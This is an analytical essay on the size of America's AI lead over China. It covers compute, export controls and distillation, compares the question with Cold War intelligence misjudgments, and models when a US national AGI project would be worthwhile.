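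After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Bloggers who looked at the model more closely disagreed. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put it at least four months behind and guessed six, because it seemed better on benchmarks than in use. Scaling01 predicted that nobody would talk about China catching up once OpenAI and Anthropic released the larger models they were holding back. Both companies have since released stronger models, and estimates of the gap have risen again. On 12 November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Two weeks later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to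 nine months behind.

The US lead seems to have stayed at roughly half a year since early 2025, shrinking after a big Chinese release and growing after an American one. It is clearly smaller than people believed before DeepSeek's R1. In March 2025 the Washington think tank CSIS still said the US could hope for a lead of "a year or two" at most, according to *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025).

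The difference in ability can grow even when the gap in months stays the same. If AI improves twice as fast, a model six months behind is twice as far behind in ability. Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models corresponded to 8 points on its index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so American progress had probably sped up.

### The newest Chinese models

DeepSeek no longer leads the Chinese companies. By April 2026, rival models from Moonshot and Z.ai did about as well as DeepSeek's V4 on most public tests, and the Council on Foreign Relations judged the differences within China to be much smaller than the gap with the US. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then moved ahead of DeepSeek. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max came out soon after Kimi K3, and NDTV lists it alongside the other two, but its exact place in the group is uncertain.

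Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported Z.ai's own figures for both skills. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5, but 54.4% at building attacks from them, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

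China also has many more developers near the frontier than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers and compares the situation to Uber Eats, Intel and Stanford all building competitive models. The most unusual is Meituan, a food-delivery company, whose LongCat 2.0 became one of the three most used models on a large marketplace within weeks of its release in June. Having so many developers makes one company's failure less likely to set China back, but it also splits a limited supply of chips among them.

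### Chips, money, power and people

Compute is the biggest American advantage. Wang puts US capacity at roughly seven times China's. Dario Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year. As a rough estimate, a lab with a seventh of the compute would then have to wait about 17 months to train an equally capable model. Chinese labs trail by only about six months, so other factors must be narrowing the gap.

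Part of the explanation is that American companies don't pool their chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the assumptions behind a scenario of the US–China contest, points out that the compute in a single project is what counts. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, though Google doesn't use all of it for AI, while OpenAI has 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China has about 15% of the total and puts most of it into one national project, which could then match or beat OpenAI.

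The most plausible way for China to catch up on compute is to pool what it has, but this looks harder if Wang is right that the US has seven times as much. Any American company with a seventh of the US total would then have as much compute as all of China. There is also no sign that Beijing has started pooling compute.

In a comparison for Congress, Chan found a similarly large American lead in planned spending. Moonshot's sales were running at only around $300 million a year in June, according to NDTV.

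China can make AI chips good enough to train a strong model, as Meituan showed by training LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. But it can't make enough of them. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, says in a news report in Egypt Independent that Chinese developers "can't get the volume", because US restrictions on equipment also hold back the chipmakers.

China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. American data centres often wait years for a grid connection. But power is of little use without chips, so this advantage will matter much more if Chinese chip production grows sharply.

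China also has plenty of talented researchers, and it accounts for 41% of the top AI papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report. But Wang writes that many Chinese researchers move to America, partly for the pay and partly because they get far more compute there. China is therefore also losing researchers because of the chip shortage. The travel limits on senior researchers may keep some of them at home, but probably won't make those already abroad keener to return.

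### What export controls do, and how Chinese companies get around them

Chinese companies can keep producing competitive models even if the controls work. Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that controls can more easily limit a whole country's AI industry than stop one training run. A company with a few thousand good chips can still train an impressive model, but it will struggle to run many experiments at once or serve millions of users.

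Benchmarks therefore miss much of the controls' effect, because they measure how good a model is, not how many copies of it a country can run. This weakens the argument in eyeonchina's *Where Are They Now* that the controls have failed to open a significant gap between the best models. Even if that is true, the controls may still have left China with far less AI to use.

President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing has limited the effect. In January 2026 it told customs agents to block the chip and companies not to buy it unless they had to, and around the middle of 2026 it still hadn't officially cleared the imports. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but large numbers of them would help Chinese labs a great deal, so the size of the compute gap now depends partly on whether Beijing lets them in.

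Smuggling makes the gap harder to measure. US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are banned in China. CFR points out that DeepSeek named its chips in its V3 report but not in its V4 report. The omission is suspicious but doesn't prove anything. City Journal, an American magazine that wants stricter enforcement, cites two analysts, Grunewald and Fist, who expect smuggling to become China's main source of AI compute. If they are right, any estimate based on legal sales and domestic production will understate China's compute.

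A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing anything. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, lists this alongside smuggling as a way around what it calls a large and growing deficit in computing power.

The House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party covered all these routes in its report "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", which the news agency ANI described in mid-November (*US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, 2026). The committee found that China remains the world's largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, legally buys large numbers of advanced AI chips, smuggles others, and extracts the abilities of American models through industrial-scale fraud. It wants Congress to pass four bills. One would let the Commerce Department regulate remote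 access to chips as it regulates exports, and another would tie chip sales to what China can make for itself.

The first two routes are legal. The report's title emphasizes theft, but some of the American lead is being lost through legal sales. Washington could close both routes without having to catch smugglers, though closing the equipment route would need help from allies whose companies make many of the machines.

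### How much comes from distillation?

On 20 November 2026, the select committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Federal investigators had found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of go-betweens to collect American models' answers. The committees also said that American firms were helping supply the data that trains Chinese models.

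They also wrote that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as hacking. An American developer had reported in September, and may have told them directly, that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If that model was GLM-5.3, it came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nearly six months after Anthropic's staff first had it. In that case, the six-month assumption was about two months too long if measured from the announcement, but nearly right if measured from when staff first had the model.

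Few people doubt that Chinese labs distil American models, but there is disagreement about whether it is wrong and how much it helps. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation by pointing out that it is a widely accepted technique. Anthropic may have used it to make Fable 5 from Mythos Preview, but it would have been distilling its own model, whereas the Chinese labs are accused of using fake accounts to distil other companies' models.

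How much Chinese companies benefit from distillation is the more important question, and nobody has published a good measurement. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies' efficiency. Most of those who comment on distillation have something to gain. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt it and tighten chip controls, both of which would hurt Anthropic's competitors, and Chinese institutions have reason to play the practice down.

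The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at building attacks. The publicly available American models have safeguards against such requests, so a lab copying their answers would find few examples to learn from. But Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 then scored 54.4% on the same test, on which the government testers had given GLM-5.2 24% and Kimi K3 32%. Different test set-ups may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it. If The Decoder is right about Kimi K3, Z.ai must have developed most of this skill itself.

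### Could a follower arrive first?

Distillation alone can't put China ahead, because a lab can copy only what a stronger model has already produced. The lab also needs access to that model. If American companies kept their best models for their own researchers, Chinese labs couldn't distil them, and the American lead could grow for months before outsiders noticed.

But a lab can start by copying and then go further. AlphaGo first learned Go by imitating human games and then played against itself until it could beat the best human players. A Chinese lab could get close to the frontier by distillation and then improve by reinforcement learning, at least in maths and programming.

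On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. scaling01's trend lines for the two countries cross in late 2027 on that index, but never cross on Epoch's. The projected crossing is weak evidence that China will overtake the US, because followers improve quickly partly by knowing which methods work and having better models to learn from, and a Chinese lab would lose both advantages once it caught up.

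China could still get to AGI first if US labs slowed down, by choice or because of regulation, and Chinese labs didn't. It could also get there first if AGI requires one new idea, such as a method for continual learning, and a Chinese researcher finds it. China has dozens of capable developers, so it has a real chance of finding one. But if AGI mainly requires more compute, a Chinese lab is very unlikely to be first while the US has seven times as much compute as China and Beijing leaves China's compute divided among many companies.

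Stealing an American model would at best let China match the United States in model capability, and China would have fewer chips to run the model on. The same shortage would limit what China could do with a breakthrough of its own. American labs could probably reproduce it within months, as Chinese labs have done with American breakthroughs, and then run several times as many copies of the resulting model.

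## How earlier assessments of rival weapons programmes went wrong

American officials have badly misjudged secretive rivals' progress on new weapons, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. They feared a German atomic bomb that was nowhere near completion and a Soviet missile lead that didn't exist. But they expected the first Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years later than it came, and for more than a decade they didn't grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Historians study failures more than successes, so these four cases are more useful for understanding why such estimates go wrong than for judging how often they do.

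### The German bomb

The fear of a German atomic bomb that prompted Einstein's letter of August 1939 was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists had stayed in Germany, and the German government had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had just seized. Refugees such as Leo Szilard knew how good the German scientists were.

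But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. German physicists kept working on a small reactor, which never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US Army took over the American programme that same year.

British intelligence officers had suspected since early 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one, but General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted stronger evidence. Proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg and concluded the same.

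The project continued after the discovery. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. By then the US was planning to use the bomb against Japan, and Groves had to justify what the project had cost. Starting the project on thin evidence was defensible in 1942, but it is more worrying that losing its original justification made so little difference.

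### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched the Sputnik satellite. American analysts knew the missile worked, but they did not know how many the Soviets would build.

| When analysts made the estimate | Period it covered | CIA or majority view | Air Force view | Actual Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
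| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 | 2 at the end of the year |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | About 4 |
| September 1961 | Mid to late 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | About 4 |

The first row comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the figure of four comes from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The United States had its first ICBM ready in September 1959, before the Soviets did, and never fell behind.

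The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* explains how analysts reached their February 1960 figures. They had little evidence about deployment, so they relied partly on what they thought a Soviet planner ought to want. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire in mid-1961 could severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Building that many would have required a crash programme, and they saw no sign of one. They therefore assumed that Soviet leaders wanted a smaller force, big enough to deter an attack or strike first, and settled on an estimate of 140 to 200.

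This method overlooked the possibility that a country could want a powerful missile force but skip a generation of missiles, as Soviet leaders had probably chosen to do. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) explains that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so the Soviets built only a few and worked on a better one.

The analysts learned this mostly from satellites. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's history published by the CIA, reports that the first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, reported that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was bluffing. Even then, although one photograph could reveal a missile site, the analysts had to search most of the country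 before they could say that there were hardly any.

Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted this as fact. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

Self-interest explains less of the overestimate of Soviet missiles than people often suppose. The Air Force stood to gain money if the Soviet missile force was thought to be large, and John F. Kennedy gained a campaign issue for the 1960 election. But the Army and Navy had less to gain, and in February 1960 they still forecast about 140 missiles for mid-1961, compared with the Air Force's 185. Both forecasts were more than 30 times too high.

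According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes of 1957 led the US to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a later tape in which Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told Kennedy that the myth of the missile gap had done "great harm".

After correctly abandoning their belief in a missile gap in 1961, analysts made the opposite mistake and were too slow to notice the real Soviet build-up that followed. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that they tended to underestimate Soviet missile forces in the 1960s because they didn't recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the United States.

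### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts first estimated in October 1946 that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) finds that their later forecasts were more precise but less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Truman that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 but most likely in mid-1953 (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*).

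The Soviets tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American plane picked up radioactive traces on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska. According to Burr (2009), the people who detected the test were so poorly connected to the CIA's analysts that the analysts repeated their forecast of a first Soviet bomb in 1953 on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test.

The forecast depended mainly on estimates of the Soviet uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the US and Britain had bought up supplies elsewhere. Analysts also trusted Western export controls to keep the necessary equipment out of Soviet hands. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small test reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in two years and seven months,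 so the analysts put the earliest possible Soviet bomb in January 1950.

But the Soviets already knew that a bomb was possible, had captured or recruited German scientists, and could read the US government's published account of its project. They also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, who Burr says saved them a year or two. As late as 1950, the CIA's analysts didn't believe this spying had helped.

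Analysts also rejected a very good clue. From December 1946, a chemical engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making extremely pure calcium for the Soviet Union. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and analysts knew of no other reason to make so much of it. They worked out that the shipments implied two large reactors for making plutonium. But they then decided, based on old surveys, that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for such a project. Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

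Hillenkoetter told Congress that his agency's estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date it gave, but not of the date it called most probable. A president who had planned for the earliest date would have been nearly ready.

The effects of the mistake are hard to separate from the effects of the bomb itself. Burr writes that the loss of the American monopoly encouraged officials to propose massive military spending in 1950 and emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. Both might have happened even if the CIA had forecast the test correctly, but American leaders would have had longer to prepare.

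### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, and was breaking the treaty from the day it came into force in 1975. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities. Some of them could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year in preparation for a war.

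Western governments were only partly fooled. In April 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The American Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Assessment* (1980) put a "high probability" on an active weapons programme there, although the State Department thought there was too little evidence of current production.

The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) came even closer. It described secret research on genetically engineered weapons at laboratories across the country, and civilian factories that could switch to making them within weeks. But the CIA couldn't firmly connect this research with the weapons tests it knew about. The report also treated the "yellow rain" attacks in Southeast Asia as fact, though many scientists now attribute the yellow rain to bee droppings. A sceptical reader in 1985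 had some reason to doubt the report.

The full size of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. In *Under the Microscope*, Zabrocka (2013) used declassified American documents to study why the discovery had taken so long. She mainly blames the close resemblance between vaccine research and weapons research. The Soviets exploited this by putting much of the work under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian biotechnology organisation.

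Western governments had also stopped looking hard for Soviet biological weapons. After the US gave up its own in 1969, intelligence desks closed and experts retired or moved to other work, according to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999). In 1979, the year of the anthrax outbreak, a senior British official called the threat nebulous. Many in the West had decided that biological weapons were not worth having and expected the Soviets to agree, but Davis writes that the Soviets couldn't believe the Americans would be so foolish as to give theirs up.

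The FBI and the US Army had made that harder to believe by using a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false information, including, after 1969, a claim that the US was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the deception didn't cause the decision to break the treaty. But in an earlier book, he and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Both claims could be true, since a government can decide to cheat for its own reasons and then cheat on a larger scale because it thinks its rival is cheating too.

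Because they underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme, Western governments neglected their defences and put little pressure on Soviet leaders over anything but Sverdlovsk. But better information didn't solve the problem quickly. American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to 15 times in 1990 and 1991 but failed to get it closed.

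### Which mistakes carry over to AI

The first recurring mistake was to infer intent from capability. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and many people took these as forecasts of how many they *would* build. Americans who saw DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Beijing was racing to AGI made the same mistake.

The Soviet bomb is also a warning about judging a rival's capability. AI chips are now what uranium ore was in 1947, the input that outsiders can estimate and export controls can restrict. Chinese labs, like Soviet physicists, can also learn from a rival's published work and copy methods that they know will work. If a Chinese model turned out much better than the estimated chip supply allowed, analysts should seriously consider that the estimate was wrong. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how much compute AGI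 needs, whereas a first bomb needs a fixed amount of uranium.

Analysts also assumed that their rivals thought as they did. An American who expects AGI within a few years may find it hard to believe that Xi Jinping doesn't, and one who thinks AGI is hype may be too quick to assume that Xi agrees. Reading Chinese plans and speeches can help prevent this, but only if readers don't decide beforehand what they must mean. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about Washington.

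Self-interest can also distort claims about Chinese AI, but in more than one direction. American AI companies gain from alarm about China, while chipmakers that want to sell there gain from the belief that export controls don't work. Chinese labs, like Khrushchev, have reason to exaggerate their progress. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but not to assume the opposite, since in 1960 the agencies with less to gain were almost as wrong as the Air Force.

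Finally, Soviet secrecy hid both weakness in missiles and strength in biological weapons. So if Chinese labs stopped publishing, outsiders couldn't tell from that alone whether the labs had pulled ahead or fallen behind.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Analysts of Chinese AI can download many of China's best models and test them, whereas Cold War analysts could not easily obtain Soviet missiles to test. Satellite images can also show large data centres and the power lines and cooling equipment that serve them.

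Outsiders can't see a lab's unreleased models or its newest training methods. They also can't easily tell what a data centre is for, because it looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model or running one for customers. Satellite images might therefore settle an argument about a "compute gap", as they settled the one about the "missile gap", without showing whether China was racing to AGI.

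AI is more like biological weapons than missiles in that the same equipment serves ordinary and secret purposes, and the best evidence may come from an insider. China's travel limits on senior AI researchers would make it harder for one of them to defect as Pasechnik did, whether or not Beijing intended that.

Slow corrections are a bigger problem in AI than they were in the Cold War. American analysts needed about four years to correct the missile gap estimates, and well over a decade to learn the size of the Soviet germ programme. A four-year-old estimate of a rival's AI ability would be useless. This is one argument for a dedicated unit to track rivals' progress, such as the "Geopolitics Division" that Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

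### Gibbons's case against nuclear analogies

Three of these four cases involve nuclear weapons, and some experts think comparing AI with nuclear weapons does more harm than good. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. They are common in Washington. Besides the USCC's recommendation, she cites the energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

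Gibbons thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI: who controls the technology, how to make it safe, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. She first points out that an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, and that the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a powerful model. She finds this comparison useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

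The comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down because a nuclear attack kills people directly, within about half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, through strangers who use it for cyberattacks, for example, or to develop biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two other experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful, general and improvable technology to the public. She wants the US government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a crash programme would be hard to reconcile with that.

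Supporters of a national project could reply that the nuclear comparison captures their main concern, that AGI might quickly change the balance of military power, and that comparing AI with electricity or the internet would hide this possibility. But this reply assumes that AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which the atomic bomb did not.

Gibbons gives good reasons not to treat an AI model as if it were a bomb, but earlier weapons programmes are still a useful comparison for how people judge a rival's progress. The people making intelligence estimates made similar mistakes about bombs, missiles and germs, which have little in common as technologies, so they could make them again with AI even if it resembles none of the three.

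This reply does little to help supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI. If they use the wartime project as a model, they also have to account for its leaders' decision to continue after learning in November 1944 that there was no race with Germany.

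## How a mistake about China changes the case for a project

The simple model below illustrates how much the case for a US project depends on what Americans believe about China. Some of its numbers are based on evidence and others are little better than guesses, so the results are not forecasts.

### A simple model

If there is no US project, China reaches AGI first with probability

p = i × c1 + (1 − i) × c0

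where i is the chance that Beijing makes a national push for AGI, c1 is China's chance of arriving first if it does, and c0 is its chance if it leaves AGI to companies. The value of i is a judgement about intent, while c1 and c0 are judgements about capability.

A project would cut China's chance by a share D, at a cost of K. It would also add r to the probability of a catastrophic accident, such as losing control of the AI, with harm H. And China might react by trying harder, which would raise p by g. If L is the loss from China arriving first, the expected losses are:

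- without a project: p × L
- with a project: (1 − D) × (p + g) × L + K + r × H

The project pays if it makes the total smaller, which happens when p is above

p* = [(K + rH)/L + g(1 − D)] / D

This is the threshold probability. Suppose that L and H are both 100, K is 0.5 and D is 0.3. The threshold then depends on how China reacts and how dangerous the project is:

| | China doesn't react | China reacts | China reacts and the project is riskier |
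|---|---|---|---|
| Added accident risk (r) | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Rise in China's chance (g) | 0 | 5 points | 5 points |
| Threshold (p*) | 12% | 23% | 47% |

In the middle column, the cost and the accident risk come to 3.5% of L. China's reaction adds another 3.5% (0.05 × 0.7), and dividing the total of 7% by 0.3 gives 23%.

Suppose China has a 30% chance of reaching AGI first with a national push and a 10% chance without one. An analyst who thinks a push is 80% likely should put p at 26%, while one who thinks it is 20% likely should put p at 14%. Their disagreement about a push changes the decision only at the middle threshold. Both should favor building at the 12% threshold and reject it at the 47% threshold.

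A different view of Chinese capability changes the result more. If China's chance is only 10% with a push and 3% without one, the analyst who is 80% sure of a push should put p at about 9%, and the project fails at all three thresholds.

### Where the values come from

The project's cost, K, matters least. Doubling it would raise the middle threshold only from 23% to 25%. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and the Apollo programme 0.8%, shares that would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Three years at Apollo's rate would cost about $730 billion. Setting K at 0.5 for a project of that size implies that if China arrived first, the United States would lose 200 times as much, or nearly five years of GDP.

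The share D matters much more. The middle threshold would fall to 12% if the project cut China's chance by half, and rise to about 38% if the project cut it by only a fifth. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a project on Apollo's scale could bring forward the growth of training compute by about two years, and that pooling American companies' compute would by itself gain about one year. Since then, American companies have raised their own spending so much that government money would probably add less. Pooling would still help, although it might leave fewer independent teams to find any new idea that AGI requires.

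*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has the closest published model to this one, offers a check on the accident risk, r. It assigns racing to superintelligence a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. But the 15% compares racing with a complete pause, whereas r is only the risk a project would add to the risk that American companies already run. If a project raised that risk from 15% to 18%, r would be 3%.

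A project could also reduce the risk, if it ended the competition among American labs and took more care than they do. If r is minus 2%, the middle threshold falls to about 7%. China's chance is higher than that even without a national push, so the project would be worthwhile whatever Beijing intended. This may be the best argument for a project, but supporters would have to show that a government in a hurry would be more careful than the companies.

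Setting H equal to L treats losing control of AI as no worse than China reaching AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If H is twice L, the middle threshold rises to 33%, and the project isn't worthwhile even if Beijing is certain to push.

### When beliefs about intent matter

Since p is an average of c1 and c0, it always lies between them. Beijing's intentions can therefore change the decision only if the threshold also lies between c1 and c0, which here means between 10% and 30%. If the threshold is below 10%, the threat from Chinese companies alone is enough to justify a project. If it is above 30%, a project isn't worth having even against a determined Chinese government.

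A mistake about intent can change p by at most the difference between c1 and c0. That difference is large if the state could add a lot, for example by pooling chips that are now spread among many companies. It is small if AGI depends mainly on one new idea, because DeepSeek might find that idea with or without Beijing's help. If China's chance were 25% without a push and 30% with one, being completely wrong about Xi Jinping's plans would change p by at most five percentage points, and Americans could still make the right decision.

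A mistake about capability has no such limit, because it can change both c1 and c0. It can also make intent irrelevant. In the pessimistic view of Chinese capability, a push gives China only a 10% chance, so p is below the lowest threshold even if China is certain to push.

Roussel and colleagues' model is set up differently but has a similar middle range. Two states each decide whether to race or pause, and the loss from an uncontrolled superintelligence is C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and moderate technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above about 0.8, but should pause alone only if C is above about 2.2. Between those figures, it should match its rival's choice.

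### A needless project and a missing one

The US government could build a project it didn't need, or fail to build one it did. This table gives the net result of building, in units where L is 100:

| | China doesn't react | China reacts | China reacts and the project is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing is pushing (p = 30%) | +5.5 | +2 | −5 |
| Beijing isn't pushing (p = 10%) | −0.5 | −4 | −11 |
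| Chance of a push needed to justify building | 8% | 67% | No chance is high enough |

If China wouldn't react to a US project, failing to build a needed one is 11 times as harmful as building a needless one. It would then make sense to assume the worst about Beijing, as Michael Kuiken of the USCC recommended. If China would react, building a needless project is twice as harmful as failing to build a needed one, so the government should be fairly sure the project is needed before starting it.

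If Beijing isn't pushing for AGI, a US project could make China more likely to get there first by provoking it to start. Suppose China's chance of arriving first is 10% without the project. Beijing's reaction to the project raises that to 15%, and the project then cuts it by 30%, to 10.5%. The United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and run a greater risk of an accident, and China would be slightly more likely to win.

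For the same reason, supporters can't justify the project just by calling a Chinese victory an unlimited loss. As L grows, the money and the accident risk matter less by comparison, but the harm from China's reaction grows with L, because the reaction makes that loss more likely. With g at 5 points, the threshold never falls below about 12%, however large L is.

Treating g as fixed somewhat understates the case for the project, though. When a push adds 20 points to China's chance, a g of 5 points means that the project makes a push 25 percentage points more likely. The project would provoke less if Beijing were already pushing. If it provoked nothing in that case, building would gain 5.5 when Beijing is pushing and lose 4 when it isn't, so a 42% chance of a push would be enough to justify building.

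The model also leaves out some risks of a race. Rendall and colleagues add that China might go to war before it was left behind, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator in the United States. Both risks would count against a project even if China were racing to AGI.

### What a lead of months is worth

In the model, L is the same whether China arrives a week ahead or two years ahead. But premise 3, that the first country gains lasting dominance, is much more plausible if the lead is long.

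In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be worth as much as the lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology that he thinks decided the Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30, but the current American lead, about half a year by most estimates, would be worth only five. Aschenbrenner says a few months could still be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough, so his case for valuing such a short lead depends on an intelligence explosion.

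Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. They suggest that a country with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. A country that is behind can also steal the leader's models, distil them or sabotage its data centres. Experts put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of computer security, and only level five would keep out a determined major government. An intelligence explosion might not help the leader, because it would make losing control of the AI more likely, in which case no country would dominate.

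*Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) argues that the winner would also have to turn AGI into wealth and military strength at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. Factories and armies take time to change, so a rival could catch up in AI before the leader had gained much from being ahead.

Some of this disagreement is about what kind of race it is. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes an "indefinite" race as one with no clear finish line, in which any win or loss can be reversed. It also warns that if China developed economically transformative AI first, the gap between the two economies could grow exponentially, so even a reversible loss could do serious economic harm. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, hopes that democracies can secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company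 of treating its beliefs about the contest as beyond question.

In the model, doubts about premise 3 reduce L. If there is only a 50% chance that arriving first brings lasting dominance, and arriving first is otherwise worth little, L falls to 50 and the middle threshold rises from 23% to 35%. The case for the project then fails even if Beijing is certainly pushing for AGI, so someone who doubts premise 3 can reject the project without knowing China's intentions.

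A lead might also be valuable because the leader could slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner writes that a two-year lead instead of a two-month one "could easily make all the difference" to safety, and imagines a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on making its AI safe. At present, a six-month delay would use up the whole American lead.

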